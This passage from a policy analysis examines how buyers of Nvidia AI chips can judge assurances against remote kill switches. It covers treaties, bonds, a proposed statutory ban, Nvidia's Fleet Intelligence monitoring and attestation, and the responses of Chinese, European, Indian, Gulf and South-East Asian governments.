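Under a treaty, disabling a country's chips would breach an obligation to that country, which could then retaliate or go to an international court. The treaty could also require a long notice period before either side withdrew. Three years' notice would cover most of a chip's working life, so a buyer could replace its hardware before the protection ended.

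The issuing state could break the treaty or claim an exception. Many trade and investment treaties let each government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. A government could also accuse the buyer of diverting chips and suspend the agreement on that ground. Within the United States, Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress.

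Iran tested this kind of protection when it argued that renewed American sanctions violated a 1955 friendship treaty between the two countries. On 3 October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to stop obstructing certain exports to Iran, including spare parts and services needed for the safety of civil aircraft. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. The case is discouraging for a rival hoping to secure chip parts and updates by treaty. An ally such as Japan might do better, because breaking a treaty with it would damage a relationship the United States values.

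Arbitration lets the parties choose judges from outside either country. More than 170 states have joined a 1958 convention on enforcing arbitration awards, so a buyer that won against a vendor could pursue the vendor's assets in most major economies. Governments are harder to collect from, because much of their property is immune from seizure. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won $50 billion against Russia in 2014 and were still trying to collect more than ten years later, which would be too slow for a buyer whose chips last three years.

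### Money held as a bond

If the issuing state or vendor deposits money in advance, the buyer doesn't have to collect compensation from it afterwards. After the 1979–81 hostage crisis, the United States and Iran agreed to put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into an account in the Netherlands, which a tribunal in The Hague used to pay Americans with successful claims. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Americans received more than $2 billion through the tribunal, even though the two governments had no diplomatic relations.

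This is evidence that a bond can work between enemies, but Iran stopped topping up the account in the early 1990s, and the tribunal ruled in 2000 that it had broken its obligation. The United States also had leverage because it was holding Iran's money when the two sides made the deal. A buyer of AI chips has no comparable leverage over the United States, though it could hold back part of the purchase price and release it over the life of the chips.

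The size of the bond would determine whom it deterred. A deposit equal to the price of 10,000 H100s, at $30,000 each, would be $300 million. A vendor would notice the loss, but the US government spends that much in less than half an hour. In a serious crisis, the bond would work more as insurance for the buyer than as a deterrent to a state, and the payout would be of limited use if nobody would sell the buyer replacement chips.

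The parties would also have to agree on what triggers payment. A lapsed licence would be easy to prove to an arbitrator, unlike random-looking errors or spying. If withholding updates also triggered payment, the vendor might insist on an exception for sanctions, which would defeat much of the purpose.

### A statutory ban on disabling chips

Congress could replace the Chip Security Act's disclaimer with a prohibition. A useful ban would bar any American agency or company from disabling or slowing a lawfully exported chip without its owner's consent, and bar agencies from asking for features that make this possible. It would also need to cover firmware updates, which a ban that applied only at the time of sale would miss.

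American law already offers some protection against remote disabling. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to deliberately damage a computer without authorisation, and covers many foreign computers. A vendor that disabled a customer's chips on its own initiative would risk prosecution. But the Act exempts lawfully authorised activity by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which is what buyer governments fear most.

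A ban without that exemption could bind the president, because the law on covert action does not let the president authorise anything that violates an American statute. To disable chips legally, the president would first have to persuade Congress to change the law, which would probably give the buyer some warning. The ban would also give a vendor a legal reason to refuse a secret request, but it would not oblige anyone to keep supplying updates or spare parts.

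Congress would probably want an exception for smuggled chips, and the president would probably want a waiver for emergencies. A lawful buyer might accept the smuggling exception if a court had to decide which chips were smuggled. A general national security waiver would remove most of the ban's value, since any government disabling another country's chips would presumably cite national security.

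Even a ban that looks firm can fail. In 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that surveillance law required. Telephone companies helped, and the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. Customers sued the companies, but in 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity. A vendor that helped to disable an enemy's data centres in wartime could reasonably hope for similar immunity.

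## Evidence from use: Nvidia's assurances and its monitoring software

Until Congress forbids kill switches, buyers depend largely on the vendor's assurance that its chips contain none. Nvidia gave that assurance in August 2025, soon after Chinese officials questioned it about claims that someone could track its chips and shut them down remotely. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes those claims. Nvidia has since released its own monitoring software, so buyers can compare its assurance with its actions.

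### What Nvidia said in August 2025

Nvidia wrote that its chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that trustworthy systems "never will be" built that way. Much of the statement argued against American policymakers who wanted mandatory off-switches. Nvidia pointed out that its chips also run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

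Nvidia did not object to all remote features. It argued that people accept software that can find or wipe a lost phone because the software is optional and the user controls it. It favoured monitoring, bug reporting and patching on the same terms, "with the user's knowledge and consent".

By Fearon's test, the denial alone is very weak evidence for a buyer, though probably slightly better than none, since a listed company that knowingly lies about its main product risks lawsuits and leaks. Nvidia's public opposition to American proposals is stronger evidence, although the company also had foreign sales to protect.

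The statement covers what is in the chips, not updates that Nvidia might send them later, although it lists timely patching among the company's good practices.

### How an optional service became compulsory

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would show data centre operators the temperature, power use and faults of all their chips. It promised to publish the source code of the part that runs on customers' machines. It also repeated that its chips had no kill switches, backdoors or "hardware tracking technology".

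Nvidia presented the service as a maintenance tool. According to APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*, Reuters had reported that the software could also show which country a chip was in. The two accounts are compatible, because software can infer a location without special tracking hardware. But a buyer who took Nvidia's sentence to mean that nobody could track the chips would have been wrong.

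Nvidia kept its promise about the source code by releasing a version by 3 March, under a licence that lets anyone reuse and modify the code (Nvidia, 2026). The service became generally available in May as Fleet Intelligence, free of charge.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose was to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's BIS. Until then the service had been largely opt-in, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Monitoring had stayed optional for these companies for less than a year after Nvidia announced the service, and for about six months after its general release.

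The term "opt-in" was accurate at the time, and Nvidia's December announcement did not promise that the service would stay optional. But in August, Nvidia's argument for this kind of software had depended on its being optional.

The Chip Security Act did not force the change, because Congress had not yet passed it. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia announced the change the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that its best chips had reached China. Stanciuc adds that Bloomberg called it a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

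### What the agent collects and sends

Fleet Intelligence consists of a program called an agent, which the customer installs on each server, and a service that Nvidia hosts. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page for the agent, readings pass from the chip through Nvidia's driver and management software to the agent, which adds information about the server.

Nvidia's *Configuration* page lists 23 components an owner can switch on or off. Seventeen cover Nvidia's chips and the links between them, including their temperature, power, clock speed, memory, utilisation and errors. The other six cover the server's processor, memory, disk, network, operating system and software libraries. By default, the agent sends health readings every minute, an inventory every hour and attestation evidence once a day. It can also read the server's unique identifiers and its network interfaces, according to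 Nvidia's *Usage* page.

At one set of readings a minute, each server produces 525,600 sets a year, 60 times as many as hourly location pings would produce. Nvidia's service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

The agent does not collect the owner's data, code or model weights, but anyone holding a year of its telemetry could probably tell when a company began a large training run and roughly how many chips it used. The profiling component, which Nvidia's configuration example switches off, is likely to be the most revealing because it measures how busy different parts of the chip are.

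None of the 23 components reports a location. The customer assigns each server to a "compute zone", which can be a data centre, a state or a country. A smuggler could label a server in Shenzhen as being in Malaysia, so auditors need other evidence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses telemetry and communication delays to estimate each server's location. Nvidia presumably makes this estimate on its own servers, where the chips' owner can't check it.

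Nvidia can also sign an inventory report, so that an auditor can confirm that it came from the service and nobody has altered it. A valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true. If a report repeated the customer's label, it would list the server in Shenzhen as being in Malaysia and still be correctly signed.

### What a passed attestation means

In the daily attestation, which Nvidia described at the general release, the agent sends the chip's signed measurements of its firmware and settings to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and reports a pass or a fail.

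Attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. For an H100, Nvidia has to rely on reports from the software agent on the owner's server. The owner can modify that agent, so a dishonest owner could make it list chips that are really somewhere else. This weakens the system as a check on smuggling, at least for older chips.

Passing the check shows that the chip is running firmware that Nvidia released. The check can reveal tampering by a hacker or a middleman, but it offers little reassurance to a buyer that fears the issuing state. If Nvidia signed a malicious update under government orders, it would presumably record reference values for that update too, and the chip would pass.

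Buyers could still use the reference values, which anyone can download from a public service described in IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*. Several governments could compare the values they received with one another's and with measurements from their own chips, which would expose firmware made for only one of them. They would need to cooperate because Nvidia could in principle send each government a different list.

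Nvidia says the daily checks confirm that each chip's configuration is "up to date" and has not been tampered with. If BIS came to expect chips to pass these checks, a neocloud that stayed on older firmware might fail its audit. Owners would then lose the option of keeping a version they had already inspected.

### What an owner can check

The read-only agent takes readings from the chip and the server but does not change how they work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that Nvidia could not use it to switch off chips found in China. This seems correct for the released agent, but its commands run with administrator privileges, so a later version could do much more. A cautious owner should read the changes in each version and build the program itself. Kaspersky's American customers could not do this before UltraAV appeared on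 their computers.

The owner can inspect much less of the rest of the system.

| Part | Where it runs | Can the owner read the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence agent | Owner's server | Yes |
| Attestation toolkit | Owner's server | Yes |
| Chip management software | Owner's server | Partly, because one required package is proprietary |
| Chip firmware | The chip | No |
| Attestation service | Nvidia's servers | No |
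| Storage, analysis and reports | Nvidia's servers | No |

An owner can see what the agent would send by running it in offline mode, which writes the readings to local files. The agent can also send its traffic through the owner's proxy.

Once the readings reach Nvidia, the owner has to trust the company to handle them properly. Nvidia's *Architecture* page for the service's command-line tool refers to private backend code and a public interface, so outsiders can see how to request a report but not how Nvidia produces it. An owner can ask Nvidia to keep data for 30 days instead of 365 but can't confirm that Nvidia deleted it. Nvidia also says it will continuously gather "anonymous signals" about faults from all its users, but customers can't verify that the signals are anonymous.

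The owner can also test whether the chips depend on the service by disconnecting the agent. If the chips keep running at full speed for months, they don't need frequent permission from Nvidia. That would be good evidence against a short-term offline licence, but not against a hidden switch that waits for a signal.

The chips smuggled into China are in effect a much larger test. The US government would presumably like them to stop working, so one might expect it to have tried an off switch if a usable one existed. Nobody has publicly reported a mass shutdown.

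But using a switch on smuggled chips would reveal it to every other customer, so an intelligence agency would probably save it for a war. Many of the chips may also be unreachable from outside. If there is only a 20% chance that a state with a switch would have used it by now, the lack of a shutdown should lower an ally's suspicion from 20% to about 17%, and a rival's from 60% to about 55%.

### What refusal costs now

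Before 30 November, an owner who disliked Fleet Intelligence could ignore it and lose only a free dashboard. Nvidia's announcement of the requirement gives no start date and no penalty for refusing. The obvious penalty would be to stop supplying chips, which could ruin a company that rents them out.

Martin quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia. The executive worried that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved for chips. This is a sensible commercial decision, but it is much less voluntary than a phone owner's choice of whether to switch on a tracking feature.

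The neocloud's own customers may have even less say. If a ministry in Kuala Lumpur rents chips from a local neocloud, readings from those chips will go to an American company, even though only the neocloud agreed to this. The requirement as announced applies only to neoclouds, so it doesn't cover a ministry that runs its own chips. Fleet Intelligence monitored just over 100,000 chips in November, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold.

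It is also unclear how much a neocloud must disclose. The settings allow it to send the inventory and the attestation evidence without utilisation, power and the other measurements. This should be enough, because Nvidia needs only the chips' identity and location for its stated purpose. A neocloud could propose sending only this data, and if Nvidia or BIS refused, other buyers would learn that Nvidia or BIS wanted more than a way to find smuggled chips.

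An owner can disconnect a server with one command, after which the agent stops sending data. But the service's inventory report includes the dates on which each server joined and left, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page. An auditor looking for smuggled chips would need this information, but an owner who disconnected a server for privacy reasons might have to explain the decision.

### What Nvidia reportedly said in private

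Representative Foster said in a November 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had privately called chip tracking feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said Nvidia's representatives responded to the Chip Security Act's measures in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had told Congress in March that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

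Foster is the only source for this, and he wants the bill to pass. He says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. The account is still fairly believable. In 2025 he told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Nvidia also announced its own location requirement 18 days after the interview.

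If Foster is right, Nvidia let its trade association express doubts that its own engineers did not share. That is common in lobbying, and "potentially infeasible" is too vague to be a lie. Nvidia's denial of a kill switch is much more specific and would be much more damaging if false. But buyers should be wary of industry claims that something is technically impossible, particularly when the industry would prefer not to do it.

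Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Under it, advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Nvidia could not both comply with such a law and keep its August 2025 promise that its chips would never have a kill switch.

### Nvidia's independence from Washington

A vendor's promises are more credible if it would resist its own government. Events at Nvidia in November 2026 give some evidence of whether Nvidia would, but the evidence is hard to interpret.

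Jensen Huang, the chief executive, resigned that month after reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. The chair then said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump publicly called for his return on Sunday 22 November, and the board reinstated him the next day (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). CBS News reports in *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* that administration officials had spent the weekend planning his return and had offered the company assurances.

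Nvidia said that its board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident, on that basis, that Huang posed no national security risk. This doesn't prove that the board obeyed the president, because it may have wanted Huang back anyway and needed the government to settle the security question, which only the government could do. The board also said that its own meetings with Huang had satisfied it that he was candid.

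A foreign government will still notice that, within days of pressure from the White House, the board reversed its position on who should run the company. A week later Nvidia announced a new national security team of people with government experience, who will deal with the American intelligence community. A company accused of letting chips reach China has good reasons to set up such a team, but after Crypto AG some buyers will find it alarming.

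The US government also has a financial reason not to frighten Nvidia's customers away, at least in peacetime. In December 2025 the president allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, and the administration negotiated a 25% share of the revenue, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

### How much one company's record can tell a buyer

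Nvidia says its chips have no hardware kill switch, and nobody has publicly shown this to be false. Many researchers have access to the chips, and finding a kill switch would be a major discovery. However, nobody has a reliable way to find a well-hidden switch in a chip this complex, so sixteen months without a discovery only modestly supports Nvidia's denial.

The record is more informative about policies, because buyers can see when a policy changes. In about fifteen months, Nvidia went from arguing that the software should be optional to requiring it for a whole class of foreign customers. Critical press coverage and a congressional hearing seem to have been enough to change its position, and a government could apply far more pressure in a war. But the requirement concerns monitoring, and Nvidia might not comply as readily if officials asked it to disable a customer's chips. Disabling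 them would harm its business far more, and Nvidia might well go to court first.

November 2026 was also an unusual month for Nvidia, and other chipmakers might have behaved differently. The record includes no known case of the US government asking Nvidia to disable a customer's chips, so we can't tell from it how the company would respond. These limits matter less to a buyer that needs the most advanced chips and has few other suppliers. Such a buyer could ask Nvidia to write the optional terms into the purchase contract for the life of the chips, including a list of the readings that the agent may send.

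## How buyer governments have responded to assurances

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to meet American export limits. The United States had banned its sale in April and reversed the ban in July. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and China has since discouraged, blocked and partly readmitted them. Other governments have been less confrontational and mostly asked for more control over how American technology runs on their territory.

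### The H20 summons

According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC's evidence was that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

Neither point shows what was in the H20, because a mature technology may not have been installed and Congress had not passed the tracking bill. The CAC didn't name the experts, but American supporters of tracking, such as Representative Foster, had publicly made similar claims about location checks. Their claims therefore helped to make the case against Nvidia. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, was sceptical of a deliberate backdoor because the announcement gave so little detail, according to a news report that a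 reader quoted under Schneier's post.

Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices through hidden signals. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for the most secret posts, and recommended monitoring network traffic and updating operating systems regularly.

The legal threat to Nvidia was mild. A summons is not itself a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Failing a formal cybersecurity review would have cost far more. The CAC opened such a review of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, in March 2023 and failed the company 51 days later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The CAC did not open a review of Nvidia, which left it free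 to escalate or to accept an explanation.

### What would have counted as proof

The CAC asked Nvidia for "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wanted "convincing security proofs", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing says Nvidia's H20 chips not safe for China* (2025). Neither phrase specifies what a company should submit. China asked for proof that something was absent, which is very hard to provide, when it could have publicly asked for the firmware's source code, a supervised reading of the design or a share of the signing key.

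Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in August that China had asked about backdoors and that the company had made it very clear that the H20 had none, as 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service.

Chinese state media made more specific accusations. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, claimed that Nvidia's chips could perform functions such as "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor. Such a backdoor is possible in principle, but the claim isn't evidence that anyone had found one. The account also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, which no security audit could have addressed.

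CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* said that the Chip Security Act included provisions for a remote kill switch. This exaggerated the May 2025 House bill, which only ordered a study that might have led to one. CGTN's claim about trackers in Dell and Supermicro products was better supported. American officials had reportedly hidden trackers in selected shipments to catch smugglers, though these were separate devices, not features of the chips.

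China didn't have to rely on Nvidia's answers, because it already had H20s and its laboratories could open as many as they liked. China has published no proof of a kill switch, though such proof would have embarrassed Washington and helped Chinese chipmakers. This is modest evidence that its laboratories didn't find one. They might have missed a well-hidden switch, or an intelligence service might have found one and kept quiet to study it.

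### What China has allowed its companies to buy

In August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged a range of companies from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That December President Trump cleared the more powerful H200 for sale to China. Bloomberg Law's *China to Approve Nvidia H200 Buying as Soon as This Quarter* (2026) reported that Chinese officials planned a similar distinction for this chip, which would let companies buy it for selected commercial uses but bar the armed forces, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises.

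The policy on commercial buyers then changed several times. In mid-January 2026 Chinese customs authorities told agents to block H200s at the border, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when absolutely necessary, according to Dataconomy. Later that month China licensed purchases by leading companies. The US State Department then held up the exports for a security review, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026). Chinese customers stopped placing orders until they knew whether Washington would grant licences and on what conditions.

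In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. The total might be fewer than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

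By late September the Chinese government had also signalled that it would approve purchases of the RTX Pro 5500, a new Nvidia workstation card with 84 gigabytes of memory. ChinaTechNews' *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) says that the technology ministry first asked companies how many they wanted and how they would use them.

### Demand despite the warnings

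The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, worth about $35 billion, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of those orders, or roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards. The orders probably overstate real demand, because buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need.

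Reuters also examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and corporate documents, and found projects worth a combined total of more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion) that were designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The total, reported in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never go ahead (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments. Nvidia says export controls have effectively shut it out of this market, but the research firm IDC estimated that it still supplied 34% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

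Some buyers were close to the armed forces. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, bought two H200s for its management school for 874,700 yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Its cybersecurity school had also rented H200 servers, and another institute at the university had bought time on at least 24 older Nvidia chips to simulate structures and fluid flow. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported similar purchases by a supercomputing centre under American sanctions.

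This demand doesn't prove that the Chinese government was insincere. ByteDance can reasonably accept a risk that a government should refuse, because the company gets all the profit from its chips but bears only part of the harm if the United States disables thousands of Chinese data centres at once. A university laboratory may want the fastest chip its grant will cover. The purchases do suggest that many Chinese experts who know these chips well don't expect them to fail soon.

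### Fear, bargaining or protection

If China fears sabotage and spying, it should be strictest where either would do the most harm. The published rules fit this expectation. Officials singled out government and security work in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and the July 2026 approvals went to commercial companies. The university purchases fit less well. When a journalist asked about them in November, the foreign ministry criticised American blacklists, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The published reply did not mention backdoors.

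Chinese officials care whether a buyer could use a Chinese chip instead, as we would expect if they aim to protect Chinese chipmakers. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that companies seeking H200s would have to explain why a local alternative wouldn't do. The Decoder (2026) describes an earlier idea of making Nvidia's customers buy Chinese chips as well. Keeping most H200s outside the mainland is also better explained by protectionism than by fear of a cut-off, because the United States can more easily put pressure on a data centre in another country than on one in Shanghai.

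The evidence for bargaining is mainly timing. The CAC summoned Nvidia two days after American and Chinese officials finished a round of trade talks in Stockholm. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and called for talks in November 2026, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. A government that thought every Nvidia chip was sabotaged would have little reason to fight for access to them, though it might well accept them for commercial work and still keep them out of its ministries.

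American officials also gave China reasons for suspicion. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism grew after the Treasury and Commerce secretaries publicly described the H20 as a fourth-rate chip whose sale could hold back Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Such remarks can make a buyer worry about dependence even if it finds no kill switch.

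Protectionism seems to explain most of the policy towards commercial buyers, while security fears better explain the ban on sensitive uses. Better assurances could therefore have only a limited effect on Chinese purchases. Protectionist officials would still want companies to buy from Huawei, and the agencies with the most to fear from a kill switch would be the hardest to convince. The July easing supports this view because the reports attribute it to soaring demand for computing power and a shortage of good Chinese chips, even though it came two months after Nvidia's monitoring software became generally available.

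### What European buyers ask for

European governments have written their worries into the rules for buying cloud services. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a €180 million tender and published a framework for scoring each bidder's "sovereignty". Supply chain is the largest category, at 20% of the score, and covers where the hardware was made and its firmware came from. The highest rating requires complete European control with no critical dependence on outsiders, so a cloud that runs on Nvidia's chips would be very unlikely to earn it.

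France has a stricter test for clouds that handle the state's sensitive data. Its SecNumCloud standard requires providers to have a European headquarters and limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. An American company can't pass by promising to resist its own government, but it can license its technology to a European company that meets the standard. S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology and is a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, met it in December 2025.

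Other American companies have made concessions. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in January 2026 and said staff living in the EU would have a copy of the source code needed to keep it running if it lost contact with the rest of the world. Microsoft lets European customers hold their own encryption keys. The German armed forces' IT company chose a version of Google's cloud that runs in its own data centres with no outside connection.

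These concessions cover most of what buyers ask for in cloud services but much less of what they would need for AI chips.

| Request | Example from cloud services | Position for Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Local operation | Thales runs Google's technology in France | An owner can run the chips itself |
| Local keys | Microsoft's customers can hold the keys to their data | Nvidia signs the firmware |
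| Source code | Amazon keeps a copy for its European staff | Nvidia publishes its monitoring agent and part of its driver, but not the firmware |
| Audit | France's cybersecurity agency oversees the approval of clouds | Nvidia inspects some customers' sites |
| Continued service | Google's system for the German armed forces runs offline | Chips can run offline, but new firmware has to come from Nvidia |

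The keys that Microsoft's customers hold protect stored data but, unlike a share of a firmware key, give them no say over updates.

Nvidia encourages governments to depend less on foreign computing. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, reports that the company wants countries to build locally owned data centres and train models on local data. This would put the machines under local law and make access to them harder to cut off in a day, but it would also tie the country's AI programme to Nvidia's firmware, drivers and replacement chips.

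### What surveys of trust measure

In 2025, the German digital industry association Bitkom reported that 78% of companies thought Germany was too dependent on American cloud providers. The research firm Gartner surveyed 241 technology executives in Western Europe that year, and 61% said geopolitics would make them rely more on local or regional providers.

But Amazon, Microsoft and Google still held about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, so companies' spending did not yet match their stated intentions. Moving a large computer system is slow and expensive, and many customers may dislike depending on these providers but be unable to afford to switch. The surveys also asked companies about clouds, not governments about chips, and there are fewer alternatives for chips.

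American industry groups cite foreign distrust as an argument against the Chip Security Act. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents American technology companies, wrote in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that allies were increasingly expressing concerns, "albeit unfounded ones", about American technology. He predicted that Chinese companies would advertise their products as free of tracking. His members would lose from mandatory tracking, and he didn't name the allies, so this is weak evidence about any particular buyer. An American lobbyist's admission that the distrust exists is still notable.

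### India, the Gulf and South-East Asia

Since April 2025, India has required manufacturers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code to government-approved laboratories before selling the cameras there. Officials were mainly worried about Chinese spying, but the rule covers every country's products, and foreign companies failed to get it delayed. India could ask for the same access to AI servers, but its laboratories would find an AI chip far harder to examine than a camera, and Nvidia could refuse more easily than the camera makers could.

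India has also experienced a cut-off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An Indian court could put pressure on Microsoft because the company does a lot of business in India. The episode also shows that a buyer may have to worry about sanctions from governments other than the seller's own.

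Gulf buyers have had to reassure the United States. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Chinese equipment to satisfy Washington before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The investment came with an assurance agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Gulf governments presumably worry about cut-offs, but they wanted scarce chips quickly and were in a poor position to demand a share of the firmware keys.

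Malaysia and Singapore have also tried to reassure Washington. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. That July Malaysia began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or trans-ship American AI chips. The United States still listed both in November 2026 among five countries with an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Washington evidently did not consider Malaysia's permits enough assurance, and a Malaysian ministry might judge Nvidia's denial the same way.

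Malaysia has also been cautious about Chinese chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system built on Huawei's chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. A buyer that distrusts American chips may face American pressure if it chooses Chinese ones, so its purchases are weak evidence of which supplier it trusts.

### Early reactions to compulsory monitoring

Nvidia announced its monitoring requirement for foreign neoclouds on 30 November 2026, so governments have had only a few days to respond. Much of the early reaction came from the trade press. In France, Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) said that control over Nvidia's chips would no longer stop at national borders. In Germany, Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*,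 explained what data the software collects and what customers renting chips should clarify.

Public tenders may be the first real test of how much European governments object. A government could require that no telemetry from its workloads leave the EU, while Nvidia requires the neocloud to send chip identities and locations to Nvidia's service. The neocloud would then have to persuade one of them to compromise. If the government gave way, that would suggest it cared more about getting the chips than about keeping the data in Europe, but not that it trusted Nvidia.

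### Whether an assurance has changed a purchase

None of the chip purchases described here clearly depended on an assurance from the seller. Nvidia denied having a kill switch in July 2025, and within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the H20. Nvidia repeated the denial in December, and Chinese customs blocked the H200 in January 2026. The Gulf purchases went ahead when the US government approved them, and the published terms mainly protected the United States. Governments don't usually publish their reasons, though, and a private assurance may have mattered in a sale that nobody has reported.

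Cloud services provide the clearest cases of an assurance affecting what a government can buy. French ministries can put sensitive data on Google's technology when Thales runs it, because that arrangement meets a standard that Google could not meet alone. The German armed forces' supplier chose a system that it can run without a connection to Google. In both cases, Google gave up some control over the service, and the customer could check this for itself. Price and quality also affected these decisions, so it is hard to say how much the assurance contributed. Neither arrangement gives the buyer control over the firmware of the AI chips that the service runs on.
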